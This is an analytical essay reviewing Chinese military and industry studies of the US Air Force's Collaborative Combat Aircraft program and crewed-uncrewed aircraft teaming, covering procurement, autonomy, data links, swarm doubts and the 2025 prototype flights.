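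Later that year Li Wangxi, Wang Yong, Wu Wenchao and colleagues published a nine-page study in *Unmanned Systems Technology* on ways to team crewed and uncrewed aircraft in air-to-air combat. The journal had printed Zhang Xudong's conceptual article in 2021. The title describes a narrower subject than teaming in general, and a harder one than the submarine hunting Xu and colleagues studied in 2018. A wingman in air combat faces a target that moves as fast as it does and can shoot back, so the pilot has much less time to give the wingman orders.

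Liu Fangming and Wang Kai belonged to the graduate students' unit of the PLA Army's Artillery and Air Defense Academy in Hefei, which trains the officers who would have to shoot down American wingmen. According to the abstract of their *Research on Cooperative Operation of the U.S. Manned Fighter and UAV* (2023), the American military has been using tactical exercises to improve teaming. Liu and Wang review how the military has networked and upgraded its fifth-generation fighters, the F-22 and F-35, and then discuss forms of cooperation, starting with deep strikes by fighters and bombers. They focus more on how the Americans might attack than on aircraft design.

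Publication delays can make a Chinese survey look less informed than its authors were. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists teaming trials from a 1993 American project to a 2023 Marine Corps communications test. It includes Loyal Wingman and Skyborg but not CCA. The survey appeared in print in August 2024, four months after the Air Force had chosen CCA's two builders, but the authors had submitted it in September 2023, when CCA had no aircraft to test.

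The same survey grades teaming on a five-level scale, which combines two different measures:

| Level | What the crew can do | What the drone can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange data with the drone through a ground station | Follow a fixed control scheme |
| 2 | Receive the drone's data directly | Diagnose its own faults and reconfigure itself |
| 3 | Control its payload | Replan when the task or situation changes |
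| 4 | Control its flight | Cooperate with other aircraft and systems |
| 5 | Control its launch and recovery | Learn, and organize itself within a swarm |

The crew's column closely follows the NATO scale used by American Army helicopter crews, in which a higher level gives the crew more control. In the drone's column, a higher level means the drone can do more by itself. The two levels need not rise together, because an F-35 pilot has no reason to land a wingman by remote control. A very capable CCA could reach level 4 or 5 in the drone's column while its pilot used only the lower levels in the crew's column. The two-column scale therefore suits a helicopter crew with a drone better than the aircraft the Air Force was about to order.

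### An AVIC study of the program

Yang Jiahui and Zhang Yang, who both worked at AVIC's development research center in Beijing, published the eight-page *Analysis on the Development and Operation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft* in the fifth 2024 issue of *Unmanned Systems Technology*. Most of the abstract is about procurement and support, which analysts at AVIC have reason to study as well as how the Americans would fly the aircraft.

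Yang and Zhang translate the program's name as 合作式作战飞机, while Guo Zhengyu and colleagues, in *US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) Development Analysis* (2026), use 协同作战飞机. A search for one name will miss papers that use only the other. Yang and Zhang's English abstract calls CCA the "Loyal Wingman" that the Air Force is now focusing on, while their Chinese abstract describes a series of drones (无人机系列). The Chinese wording is closer to the American plan, which already allowed for several types of aircraft.

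The abstract sets out the program under five headings:

| Heading | What Yang and Zhang found |
|---|---|
| Role (装备定位) | CCA is meant to make crewed aircraft more effective |
| Acquisition strategy (采办策略) | The Air Force develops the platform and the system on two parallel lines |
| Development model (发展模式) | The Air Force develops CCA in increments |
| Training and support (训练保障) | The Air Force plans to use "flyable storage" |
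| Key technologies (关键技术) | The program emphasizes a unified architecture and artificial intelligence |

The abstract agrees with CSIS's description of the American plan on the aircraft's role. But the Air Force was less certain about the crewed aircraft in the pair than this heading suggests. In July 2024 Secretary Kendall said he was only "reasonably confident" that the next American fighter would have a pilot, and he was spending several months reviewing its design. If that fighter had become uncrewed, the Air Force would have had to rethink what CCA was meant to support.

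### Buying the airframe and the software separately

Yang and Zhang appear to use "two parallel lines" to mean the Air Force's decision to buy airframes and mission software under separate contracts. This follows Skyborg's division between an aircraft and its decision-making software. By 2024 the Air Force had signed up five companies for the software and kept their names classified.

The split widens the choice of suppliers and, according to CSIS, also makes software easier to update after safety certification. Before new flight software can go into service, officials must certify that the aircraft is safe to fly with it. Because certification is slow, companies and the government tend to avoid changing software once it is certified. With a modular design, the Air Force can certify the part that keeps the aircraft flying and leave it largely unchanged. If programmers later find a better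 way for two wingmen to search an area, they can replace the search module without repeating the whole process.

Some evidence suggested that such a division of labor could work. In March 2024, after 180 days of work, the software company Shield AI put its Hivemind piloting software on a Firejet, a small jet drone made by Kratos. A Firejet is much simpler than a CCA, so integrating the software on the larger aircraft could take longer.

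The "unified architecture" listed under key technologies is almost certainly the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the government's interface standards for CCA software. A consortium of more than 30 companies was helping to write the standards, and Navy leaders had suggested that the Navy's own drones would follow them too.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues assesses one part of the artificial intelligence problem, the division of tasks among aircraft. It rates distributed methods, in which the drones divide the tasks among themselves, as fast, flexible and robust. However, it says drones were not yet intelligent enough, and had too little computing power, to produce good plans for the whole group. A hybrid of central and distributed planning could combine the strengths of both, but it would be harder to design and would depend heavily on reliable data links.

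### Development in increments

An increment is a batch of aircraft with its own requirements. The Air Force buys a first batch using technology that is nearly ready, and sets the requirements for the next batch later. Increment 2 might be a different aircraft from a different company, so the word "increment" can mislead by suggesting features added to one aircraft. CSIS noted in 2024 that Increment 2 could have very different performance priorities, and its timing was still unclear.

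Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman lost the April 2024 round but could still bid to produce Increment 1 if they paid for their own development. The Air Force had also avoided fixing detailed requirements at the start. Lieutenant General Richard Moore, its deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, said the service wanted to ask companies what was possible before it wrote requirements that might limit them.

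Yang and Zhang summarize American development as "low-cost, fast and full-range". The program did aim for speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous, Armed and Dangerous* (2024) reported a goal of reaching initial operational capability, when a first unit can use the aircraft, in as little as five years. The F-35 took 23 years to go from its main contract to full-rate production. These are different milestones, so the gap is smaller than the figures suggest, but an analyst in the Chinese aircraft industry would reasonably notice it.

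### What "flyable storage" means

Under "flyable storage" (可飞行贮存), the Air Force would keep most CCA parked but ready for use and fly only a few regularly. General Kenneth Wilsbach described the same idea to Air & Space Forces Magazine, saying the aircraft would wait in a hangar, "ready to go", and a handful would take part in training. He distinguished this from keeping an aircraft "in a box", which the Air Force can do with the MQ-9 Reaper drone.

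Air forces fly crewed fighters often because pilots lose their skills without practice. A CCA's software does not get worse while the aircraft stays in its hangar, and engineers can load an improved version onto the whole fleet. The people who launch CCAs still need practice, as Wilsbach acknowledged. So do the fighter pilots who will command them, though these pilots could do part of that training in simulators.

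Flying less saves fuel, spare parts and maintenance work, and makes a cheaper airframe practical. Designers can save money by giving the engine a short life, which would be a poor choice if the aircraft flew several times a week in peacetime. An aircraft kept mostly in storage still has most of its flying hours left when a war starts. The risk is that a fault may develop in storage and go unnoticed until the aircraft is needed.

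Yang and Zhang write that the Air Force "plans to use" (拟用) this method. Wilsbach also presented it as current thinking, so their caution was justified. Storing the aircraft at a home base also does not settle how crews would support them near a war zone. Major General Joseph Kunkel, who directed the Air Force's force design work, later called for the two Increment 1 aircraft to share many components, as The War Zone reported in *USAF Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations*. A unit at a remote airfield could then carry fewer kinds of spare parts. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit has since flown Anduril's aircraft in an exercise to refine procedures for deploying and sustaining CCA under threat, according to *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, an account from Edwards Air Force Base in California.

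### The XQ-67A and the Fury

Yang and Zhang compared General Atomics' XQ-67A with Anduril's Fury as the two competing designs. They were right that the competition was still open, because the April contracts covered only test aircraft and the production decision did not come until 2026.

Their choice of the XQ-67A is less useful now, because General Atomics went on to build a different aircraft, the YFQ-42A, for CCA. The company developed the XQ-67A for the Off-Board Sensing Station, an Air Force Research Laboratory project for a drone that carries sensors for other aircraft. The laboratory expected such a drone to fly more slowly than its weapons-carrying counterpart and stay in the air longer. According to CSIS, General Atomics based its CCA bid partly on the XQ-67, along with its autonomy software and its Gambit family of drones. A comparison using the XQ-67A was therefore sensible in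 2024, but the aircraft's speed, range and payload figures should not be applied to the YFQ-42A.

Anduril's Fury design became the YFQ-44A. It had not yet flown in 2024, so any performance figures available to Yang and Zhang were design figures or company claims. After the first flight, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the *Global Times*, reported that the aircraft was about 6 meters long, with a maximum takeoff weight of about 2,270 kilograms and a range of about 1,300 kilometers. It noted that the aircraft was far smaller than an ordinary fighter and had far less payload and range. Those limits matter in the western Pacific, where bases are far from targets.

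### Three missions and an open list

The abstract lists three uses for CCA: reconnaissance and surveillance by several aircraft together, strikes on surface targets, and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, such as jamming radars. The English version gives the second as "strike", omitting the word 对面, which limits the strikes to targets on land or at sea.

Yang and Zhang's abstract names three missions, two of which are also on CSIS's list. It does not mention air-to-air combat, whereas CSIS listed dogfighting alongside reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The Chinese list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so Yang and Zhang may well discuss air combat in the body of the article, but the abstract does show which missions they thought most worth naming.

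In 2024, Gao Shuliang, Duan Pengfei and colleagues published a study of foreign drones in air-to-air attack in *Aero Weaponry*. Their affiliations include AVIC's missile institute in Luoyang and the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment in Beijing. According to the abstract, they weigh the advantages and disadvantages of using drones directly in air combat and propose three types of possible use based on the performance of foreign aircraft. The study thus includes their own assessment of what American and other drones might do, as well as what foreign governments had announced.

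Zhao Tuo, Zhang Xianjian and Huang Jian of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote *Mission Planning Technology for MAV/UAV Coordination Aerial Combat* (2024). Zhao also belonged to PLA unit 63850 in Baicheng, in northeast China. The abstract starts from "distributed warfare" and "mosaic warfare". Mosaic warfare is DARPA's idea of combining many cheap, specialized systems, so that losing one does little damage to the whole. The three argue that drones can cover the "blind area" of crewed aircraft in air combat, and that planners should therefore include drones in mission planning for air battles. *A Review of Research Progress on MAV/UAV Cooperative Air Combat* (2024), by Wang, Lang and colleagues, likewise describes changes in American combat concepts first, then the individual teaming programs.

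This order of presentation affects how Chinese readers understand aircraft such as the CCA. These papers present the wingman as one product of a larger American idea about spreading a force across many platforms. Budget disputes, which take up much of the American discussion, matter less in such an account.

### Cost, numbers and "quality and quantity"

Yang and Zhang conclude that CCA will move the American air force toward larger numbers, more artificial intelligence and closer coordination, giving it an advantage in both "quality and quantity" (质量与数量). This fairly summarizes what the Air Force wanted. When it chose the two companies, it said the program would deliver at least 1,000 aircraft and described the goal as "affordable mass".

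American figures from the same year suggest that the planned quantity would take longer to reach. Kendall told Congress that the Air Force would have more than 100 CCA "on order or delivered" by September 2029. That is about a tenth of the full plan, and it includes aircraft that might still be unfinished. In its draft defense bill, a Senate committee worried that the program was not putting cheap aircraft into service soon enough to meet the threat that American intelligence described.

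The Air Force's fiscal 2025 request included $8.9 billion for CCA over five years, on top of $661 million planned for 2024. At Kendall's estimate of $25 million to $30 million each, 100 aircraft would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, roughly a third of the five-year sum. Much of the rest would go to development, testing, software and preparation for service.

Whether the CCA is "low-cost" also depends on the comparison. For the price of one F-35, the Air Force could buy roughly three or four CCA at Kendall's estimate, or more than 25 Valkyries at the laboratory's target price of $3 million. Kendall strongly opposed an attempt by House members to restore that target. CSIS accepted that $25 million might be reasonable for an aircraft with good sensors and weapons, but warned that the Air Force's habits could push the price higher. The Global Hawk reconnaissance drone, also uncrewed, can cost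 $130 million or more.

Yang and Zhang's abstract mentions neither these doubts nor a price, though the full article may discuss both. The abstract presents the result that the Air Force hoped for as the likely one, at a time when American legislators and analysts were still arguing about whether the service could achieve it.

European Security & Defence's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2024) places the program within a reorganization of the US Air Force that Kendall announced in February 2024, aimed mainly at competition with China. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had called mass China's biggest advantage when she announced Replicator, a related Pentagon effort to field large numbers of drones. American officials therefore saw cheap aircraft partly as a way to catch up in numbers, while Yang and Zhang describe the same purchase as a way for the United States to get ahead in both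 numbers and quality. Officials asking for money and analysts in a rival's aircraft industry each have a reason to stress the other side's strength.

### The X-62A flights

While the Air Force was choosing its CCA builders, it also publicized the X-62A, the modified F-16 from DARPA's dogfight program. In early May 2024, Kendall rode in its front seat during a mock fight over Edwards Air Force Base against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Copp reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* (2024) that software flew the X-62A at more than 550 miles an hour and in turns of up to five times the force of gravity. The two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other as the pilot and the software each tried to force the other aircraft into a vulnerable position.

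The engineers train the software in a simulator, test it in the air, and then use the flight data to train it further in the simulator. The flight tests address a weakness of the AlphaDogfight trials, where the software flew only in a simulation with simplified rules. Air does not always behave as a model predicts, and real sensors and controls have errors and delays. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that until the software flies, "it's all guesswork". The program's safety pilots allowed engineers to try software that they would not yet trust to fly an aircraft alone.

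The X-62A flew its first dogfight under software control in September 2023, and about two dozen similar flights followed before Kendall's. Copp reports that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. Her article omits the win-loss record, the rules of the fights and the pilots' experience, so the claim is much harder to evaluate than Heron's 5-0 result in 2020. The article is good evidence that software could safely fly a full-size fighter through close combat, but weaker evidence of how often it would win.

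The Air Force also wanted the public to know about Kendall's flight, so it let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that they published nothing until it was over. Kendall said afterward that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, but also that humans would always oversee their use. His flight tested maneuvering and could not show whether software can identify the right target.

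It is unclear how the PLA's newspapers covered Kendall's flight. Zhang and colleagues leave the X-62A out of their survey's list of teaming trials. A simple explanation is that the X-62A flew against the crewed F-16, whereas a loyal wingman would fly alongside it. Any Chinese analyst who used the flight as evidence about CCA would have had to allow for that difference.

The American testers believed the flights put the United States ahead of China. Copp writes that there was no sign China had found a way to run such tests outside a simulator. This is consistent with the air combat training that *PLA Daily* publicized in 2021, which took place in a simulator. But the PLA has little reason to announce a successful flight test, and the Americans kept Kendall's flight secret until it was over.

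## 2024: what Chinese designers proposed to adopt, change or avoid

Yang and Zhang's study of CCA explains how the US Air Force buys and keeps its aircraft. In *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs*, Wang (2024) considers what kind of uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, designers should build.

Wang Haifeng submitted the article to *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* on February 20, 2024, and the journal accepted it nine days later. The journal took about ten weeks to accept the survey by Zhang and colleagues, so the editors may have invited Wang's article. He finished it before the U.S. Air Force chose the first CCA builders in April.

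Judging by his other publications, Wang probably works at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu, which designed the J-10 and J-20 fighters. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on how a swivelling jet exhaust affects aircraft with canards, the small forward wings that both Chengdu fighters have. He has also written a book on fighter maintenance and support, and in 2023 he published a study with Shi Wenqing and Chen Haixin on the requirements for teaming fighters with drones. If so, he has the technical knowledge and commercial interest of an AVIC designer.

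### The American reports behind Wang's argument

Fifteen of Wang's 48 references are American government documents. They include four Pentagon drone roadmaps, the Air Force's 2016 plan for air superiority in 2030 and a 2022 release from the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board about CCA.

Four more references are think-tank reports. Two come from the Mitchell Institute, the research arm of an association that campaigns for American air power. Heather Penny's report offers a framework for developing autonomy in uncrewed aircraft, and Caitlin Lee's deals with drones that strike deep inside defended territory. The third, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, proposes a future American air force. The fourth, from RAND Europe, is about combining operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

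These sources shape Wang's account of why air forces need new drones. He writes of "great-power competition" (大国竞争), a phrase in the titles of two of his American sources. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American Predators and Reapers mostly flew where nobody could shoot them down. The American reports are about which drones would survive against a country with modern fighters and missiles, chiefly China. A Chinese designer who takes his requirements from these reports is partly preparing for the war that American analysts expect.

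The drawback of this reliance is that think tanks close to the Air Force have reasons to describe the threat as severe and the proposed aircraft as necessary. Wang also cites a Russian defense ministry concept, a European fighter program and a Chinese study of drones in Ukraine, so he had some material to compare with the American view.

### From remote control to teamwork

Wang presents the history of military drones as a change in the relation between people and machines. Ditter's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) gives a Chinese chronology that illustrates this change. Chinese engineers began in the 1960s with the Changkong-1, a target drone that a person controlled by radio. Larger reconnaissance and combat drones followed in the 1990s and early 2000s. From the mid-2000s, designers worked on armed drones that looked like the Reaper and could do some tasks by themselves.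 Since 2021, they have concentrated more on swarms.

At first, a person steered the drone. Later, a ground crew supervised a drone that could hold its own course. When a drone teams with a fighter, the pilot has to rely on it to do its part while attending to something else, and the drone has to use the pilot's knowledge.

Wang's American references follow the same progression. The Pentagon roadmaps of 2001 to 2011 were mostly about the aircraft. A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the role of autonomy, and a 2015 report by the Air Force's chief scientist covered teaming people with autonomous systems.

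Wang concludes that a collaborative combat drone differs clearly from earlier drones in how commanders use it, what it can do and what technology it needs. He says the United States, Russia and Europe are competing to develop drones with "strong coordination and high performance" (强协同、高性能). In a 2018 white paper that Ditter quotes, AVIC aimed to make its drone industry internationally competitive by 2025 and its main drone technologies world-class by 2035.

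Wang then discusses three pairs of design aims: autonomy and coordination, distribution and concentration, and performance and cost. He joins each pair with "and" (与), which suggests that designers must balance the two aims. He does not rank the aims in his abstract, so the evidence for his preferences comes from his title, his terms and the works he cites.

### Autonomy and coordination

Suppose two drones are each searching half of a block of sky, and one detects a faint contact outside its half. A highly autonomous drone might chase it at once, which could be the best decision for that drone but would leave its half unwatched. A well-coordinated drone would first tell its partner or the pilot, but that takes time and a working data link, which an enemy can jam.

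The Americans tried to get both. A pilot assigns the tasks, and software bought separately from the aircraft carries them out. The Air Force can also give the software more freedom later without replacing the aircraft.

Wang describes strong coordination as one of the two defining features of the new drones but gives autonomy less prominence, which suggests he values autonomy mainly for what it adds to the team.

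Lü Jinhu and Ran Maopeng of Beihang University, writing with two engineers from the state electronics group CETC, treat the same problem in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*. They sort teams by how much the drone decides:

| Team structure | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Fully centralized | The crewed aircraft decides and the drones assist it |
| Partly distributed | The drones help to decide, with assistance from the crewed aircraft |
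| Distributed without a center | The drones decide for themselves and work with the crewed aircraft as equals |

Lü and colleagues think drones are still far less intelligent than pilots. But they argue that a team that depends on human direction and central command will struggle when the situation changes quickly and the enemy fights back hard. They propose developing artificial intelligence and applying it to teaming, which would allow designers to move down the table.

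They describe one possible arrangement for planning with a human on the loop, in which the pilot, the fighter's decision aid and the drone's own software each have some freedom to plan. One layer of software deals with the pilot, another divides work among the drones, and a third deals with each drone and adjusts how much control it has. The arrangement covers the division of tasks and the choice of routes, but not who may order a weapon fired.

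According to the same review, Chen Zongji and colleagues proposed a nine-level scale of autonomous control in 2011, adjusting the US Air Force research laboratory's ten-level scale to suit the development of Chinese drones.

Lü and colleagues want software and algorithms as well as advanced autonomy, for much the same purpose as the American programs. An undated Royal Australian Air Force study guide contrasts the two countries more sharply, describing the PLA as concentrating on software and algorithms and the Americans as emphasizing advanced autonomy. The Chinese reviews don't support such a clear division, because advanced autonomy consists largely of software and algorithms.

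### Distribution and concentration

A designer can put a radar, a jammer and missiles on one drone or divide them among three. Dividing the equipment keeps a single enemy missile from destroying all of it, but the drones must then exchange data before the radar on one can guide a missile from another. Three airframes also need three engines, so the group may cost more even if each aircraft is cheap.

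The Air Force chose to spread its capability by having CCA take over some of the sensing and shooting that a crewed fighter does alone. On this idea, Wang cites Air Force doctrine on distributed operations, DARPA's announcement of "mosaic warfare" and a 2018 Chinese article on the aircraft that distributed combat requires. He also cites a report on General Atomics' Gambit, a planned family of drones in which different airframes share a common core, so an air force can buy specialized drones without paying to develop each one from scratch.

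Wang presents distributing equipment as something to weigh against concentrating it, so his interest in these examples does not show that he wants China to distribute it as widely as the Americans plan to. A designer of large fighters may also see advantages in an aircraft that can fight without help.

Decisions can be spread out as equipment can, and Zhang and colleagues compare methods of making them. Central planning can find the best division of tasks for the whole group, but its exact mathematical methods cannot accurately represent a large, complicated battle and do not allow for chance or sudden changes. Faster methods, such as genetic algorithms, improve a set of trial plans step by step. They are easy to apply, but two runs on the same problem may produce different plans.

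Together with the weaknesses they find in distributed planning, this gives a designer a reason to consider a hybrid of the two.

### Performance and cost

More speed, range and stealth usually make an aircraft more expensive, so an air force can buy fewer of them and commanders become less willing to lose them.

The U.S. Air Force came to accept higher prices over the years Wang studied. By 2024 it was willing to pay about ten times the Valkyrie's target price for a drone that could carry good sensors and missiles.

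Wang's title includes the words "high performance", and the research he cites on key technologies also suggests a drone closer to a fighter than to the Valkyrie. He cites the Lockheed Martin team's paper on the AlphaDogfight trials, and a drone that only carried a radar ahead of a fighter would have little use for dogfighting skill. He also cites a textbook on aircraft hydraulics and work on flight at high angles of attack, when an aircraft's nose points well away from its direction of travel, as it may in a very tight turn.

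This evidence is indirect. Wang may have cited research on violent maneuvers to explain what designers could leave out to save money. He also cites his own work on predicting faults and on fighter support, which suggests he counts the cost of building a drone and keeping it in service.

A year later, the same journal published a much cheaper proposal. In *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, Zhang and Dong (2025) examined the costs of several American low-cost drones and the state of drone engines. To suit China's present stage of development, they proposed a swarm of medium-sized drones, each weighing more than 150 kilograms at takeoff, with folding wings and a propeller driven by a piston engine.

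Zhang and Dong proposed launching drones from boxes one after another. In each drone, a clutch would connect the propeller to the engine once the drone was outside the box, and an electric motor would unfold the wings. They wanted to solve these two mechanical problems because Chinese launchers lagged behind foreign ones, and a slow launcher would leave the first drones waiting for the last.

Zhang and Dong share the American aim of fielding many affordable aircraft, but they apply it to a propeller drone. A drone of this type and size could not keep pace with a jet fighter, so it could not replace a CCA. Like Wang, they weigh cost against capability. But Wang starts from combat beside a fighter, while they start from launching many drones over a long distance, which may explain why the two designs are so different.

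### Explainable software, narrow data links and safety

Lü and colleagues discuss in more detail than the other reviews how current software falls short of what a dependable wingman needs. They want recognition software to be explainable, so people can understand how it reaches its results, and to handle scenes unlike those it trained on.

Their own contribution concerns how such software learns. One common method describes an observation *b*, such as an image, as a matrix *A* multiplied by a list of numbers *x*. The columns of *A* act as building blocks, and *x* gives the amount of each block in the image. Training looks for the *A* and *x* that make this sum as small as possible:

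‖*b* − *Ax*‖² + λ‖*x*‖₁ + *R*(*A*)

The first term measures how badly the blocks reproduce the image. The second favors explanations that use only a few blocks, and the number λ sets how strongly it does so. The third term discourages *A* from fitting accidental details.

Ordinary training adjusts *A* and *x* as if they were independent, but the correction to each block depends on the matching number in *x*. If that number has fallen to zero, training stops correcting the block, even if the block is wrong. The team's method, cogradient descent, accounts for the connection between *A* and *x* when it adjusts them. According to the review, this makes cause and effect in training clearer and improves the software's performance.

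The team tested the method on image-recognition networks and on shrinking large models, and plans to apply it to crewed-uncrewed teaming later. The work may help engineers understand why training went wrong, but the review does not describe software that can give pilots what they need, such as a quick indication of why the drone has marked one aircraft as hostile and ignored another.

The second problem is the limited capacity of data links in battle. Lü and colleagues distinguish three ways to combine what aircraft detect. Combining raw sensor data needs so much capacity that it is better suited to sensors on the same aircraft. A fighter and a drone do better to exchange features that each has already extracted, such as a target's position and type. Combining conclusions requires the most intelligence from the drone, because it has to reach a judgment that the pilot can compare with their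 own.

The team also reports a way for a group to coordinate while each member sends only one bit at a time. As a simplified example, suppose a fighter and a drone share an estimate that the drone is flying at 9,000 meters, when it is really at 9,250. The drone sends one bit meaning "higher", and both computers raise the estimate by 400 meters. The next bit means "lower", so both reduce it by 200 meters. Two more bits raise it by 100 meters and then lower it by 50, which brings it to 9,250.

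The published method handles much harder cases, including wind and other outside disturbances, and aircraft whose behavior the designers know only roughly. But it is a mathematical result about coordinating a group. A fighter and its wingmen would need far more link capacity to share radar images, and an enemy who blocked the link completely would stop even one-bit messages.

The review's discussion of safety mainly lists unsolved problems. Lü and colleagues ask how a team can finish its mission if communications fail or a drone breaks down, and how designers can ensure that the software's decisions are safe. They say research on unexpected events is very scarce, although such events are common and can make a plan fail. They also find little research on protecting the crewed aircraft in the team, even though reducing human losses is one of the main reasons for teaming.

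The designers also acknowledge that Chinese research on cooperation between people and machines is at an early stage, with shallow theory and few applications, and that research on teams facing an intelligent opponent is not yet adequate for the air combat they expect. These admissions are somewhat credible because the designers work in the field, although researchers who point to a gap are often also seeking funding to fill it.

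### Doubts about uncrewed aircraft and swarms

Chinese authors express more doubts about uncrewed aircraft in general than about American designs. CNA, the American research institute where Ditter works, reviewed Chinese military and industry writing in 2025 and found three main concerns.

The first concern is that swarms depend on satellites and data links that may fail in wartime. An enemy can jam a relay or destroy it with a missile, and the loss of one part may weaken the whole swarm. The second is that terrain, smoke and dummy targets can hide things from a drone's sensors or deceive them when a person might notice the trick. Finally, autonomous aircraft may respond badly to situations their designers did not foresee. The writers blame this last weakness on the limits of Chinese autonomous technology.

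According to CNA, Chinese authors propose teaming people with drones as the remedy. People bring experience, intuition and initiative, while drones cost less, feel no fear and can get close to a target. In Chinese concepts that CASI has studied, a fighter stays outside the range of enemy weapons and sends orders to drones farther forward. The drones may find targets beyond the fighter's reach, or jam or deceive air defenses so that the fighter can attack with precision weapons.

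Lü and colleagues make a similar case for commanding drones from the air. They say some drones still need two or more operators on the ground, and remote control from there is too slow for a fast-changing battle. They consider moving the controls into a crewed aircraft inevitable.

Teaming only partly solves these problems. A fighter near its drones can use a short radio link instead of a satellite, which makes jamming harder but not impossible. A pilot far behind a drone also sees the enemy mostly through the drone's sensors, so a convincing decoy may deceive both.

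CASI found that Chinese authors also worry about overloading the commander in the crewed aircraft and about the cost of the system.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the commander's workload. In their review, Lü and colleagues describe a 2020 design by Roth, Schulte and others in which one person flies the crewed aircraft, another plans for the whole group, and software takes on more of the work when either has too much to do. Lü and colleagues also recommend "pinning control", in which a commander directs a few key drones and the rest follow through their links to those drones. They compare this to leading an ox by its nose. It reduces the number of orders but gives the enemy a reason to find and destroy the key drones first.

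Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Chen Jun and others on "limited intervention", in which the human intervenes in the drones' decisions only some of the time. Chinese engineers were therefore studying pilot workload well before CCA existed, and the problem would arise with any country's drones.

Other warnings also apply to drones in general. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, warned that an opponent might decipher the algorithms that control a swarm. Ditter reports that Wu wanted designers to encrypt parts of a large swarm differently and keep changing the encryption. Wu supported swarms and cited American research on flight algorithms as a success.

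A 2023 article in the magazine of China's defense industry regulator drew lessons from Ukraine. Its author wrote that larger drones are vulnerable without jammers and other defenses, and that new drones can be hard to fit into existing combat systems. He recommended regular drills in drone attack and defense, and new ways to train crewed and uncrewed units together. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that uncrewed equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers.

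None of these writers proposed giving up drones, and most of the advice concerned how to protect, control or train with them.

### Objections to particular American choices

Ditter found that PLA researchers examine American defense publications for weaknesses in drone development. But direct criticism of an American design is rare in the studies covered here. The clearest example is a 2023 article in *Weapon*, a popular magazine sponsored by the state arms maker NORINCO, about a US Navy idea for a "drone swarm mothership". The ship would displace 20,000 to 30,000 tons and use small electromagnetic catapults to launch large and medium-sized drones.

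According to the magazine, the idea failed because of Navy bureaucracy and because commanding the drones from the ship was too difficult. Only the second reason concerns the design. The article also calls Chinese progress with swarms "quite encouraging" by comparison. A popular magazine has a reason to tell Chinese readers that their country is catching up, so the article is weak evidence of what PLA planners think. It also contains no argument against pairing drones with fighters.

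Chinese authors also criticized their own country's work by comparing it with American practice. In 2021 a group writing in *Ship Electronic Engineering*, a shipbuilding industry journal, wrote that China had fallen behind in swarms because its researchers had worked mainly on flying and controlling large formations, while the Americans had moved on to swarms for particular combat missions.

Lü and colleagues also treat American methods as a standard, calling design methods based on the Pentagon's DoDAF framework the leading approach. They write that Chinese teaming designs mainly follow that framework, then modify and extend it.

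The table below marks an American choice "adopt" if a Chinese author favors it, "adapt" if the author favors a changed version and "avoid" if the author considers it a mistake. "No stated view" means that the listed evidence only describes or compares the choice. Each mark reflects the author's view, not the PLA's, and some are based on what the author implies.

| American choice | Mark | Author | Evidence |
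|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance drones that work closely with crewed fighters | Adopt | Wang | Abstract: offers suggestions for developing them |
| Command of drones from a crewed aircraft | Adopt | Lü and colleagues | Full text: call the move from ground to air inevitable |
| More decisions for onboard software | Adopt | Lü and colleagues | Full text: doubt that central human command can cope with fast combat |
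| Swarm research aimed at particular combat missions | Adopt | *Ship Electronic Engineering* (2021) | Ditter's summary: authors link China's lag to a different focus |
| DoDAF as a way to design a team | Adapt | Lü and colleagues | Full text: Chinese designers follow it with changes and additions |
| Ten-level scale of drone autonomy | Adapt | Chen Zongji and colleagues (2011) | Lü and colleagues' summary: nine levels to suit Chinese drones |
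| Large numbers of low-cost drones | Adapt | Zhang and Dong | Abstract: recommend box-launched propeller drones with folding wings |
| Ship built to launch drone swarms | Avoid | *Weapon* (2023) | Ditter's summary: authors call the concept a failure |
| Capability spread across many aircraft | No stated view | Wang | Abstract: weighs distribution against concentration |
| Higher price in return for performance | No stated view | Wang | Abstract: weighs performance against cost |
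| Drones that divide tasks among themselves | No stated view | Zhang and colleagues | Comparison table: lists strengths and weaknesses |
| Separate purchase of airframe and software, development in increments, flyable storage | No stated view | Yang and Zhang | Abstract: describes all three |

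## 2025 and 2026: Chinese studies during the American flight tests

The US Air Force flew both CCA prototypes for the first time in the second half of 2025. General Atomics' YFQ-42A took off in California on August 27, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on October 31. According to the Air Force Test Center, the first flight came less than two years after the program's launch. Foreign analysts had little to study: according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality*, the videos of the August flight show little beyond a takeoff against a mountain range. A General Atomics spokesman said only that the aircraft climbed to altitude and made "a true flight".

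Chen Yang wrote in a November 2025 article for Huanqiu that the two companies controlled their aircraft differently. Operators at a ground station flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A because the company wanted to avoid unnecessary risk and start collecting data quickly. Software flew Anduril's YFQ-44A while operators watched. It followed the mission plan, worked the flight controls and throttle, and could bring the aircraft back to land at the press of a button. General Atomics had already let the Skyborg core fly its MQ-20 in 2021, so the difference does not show that Anduril had better software.

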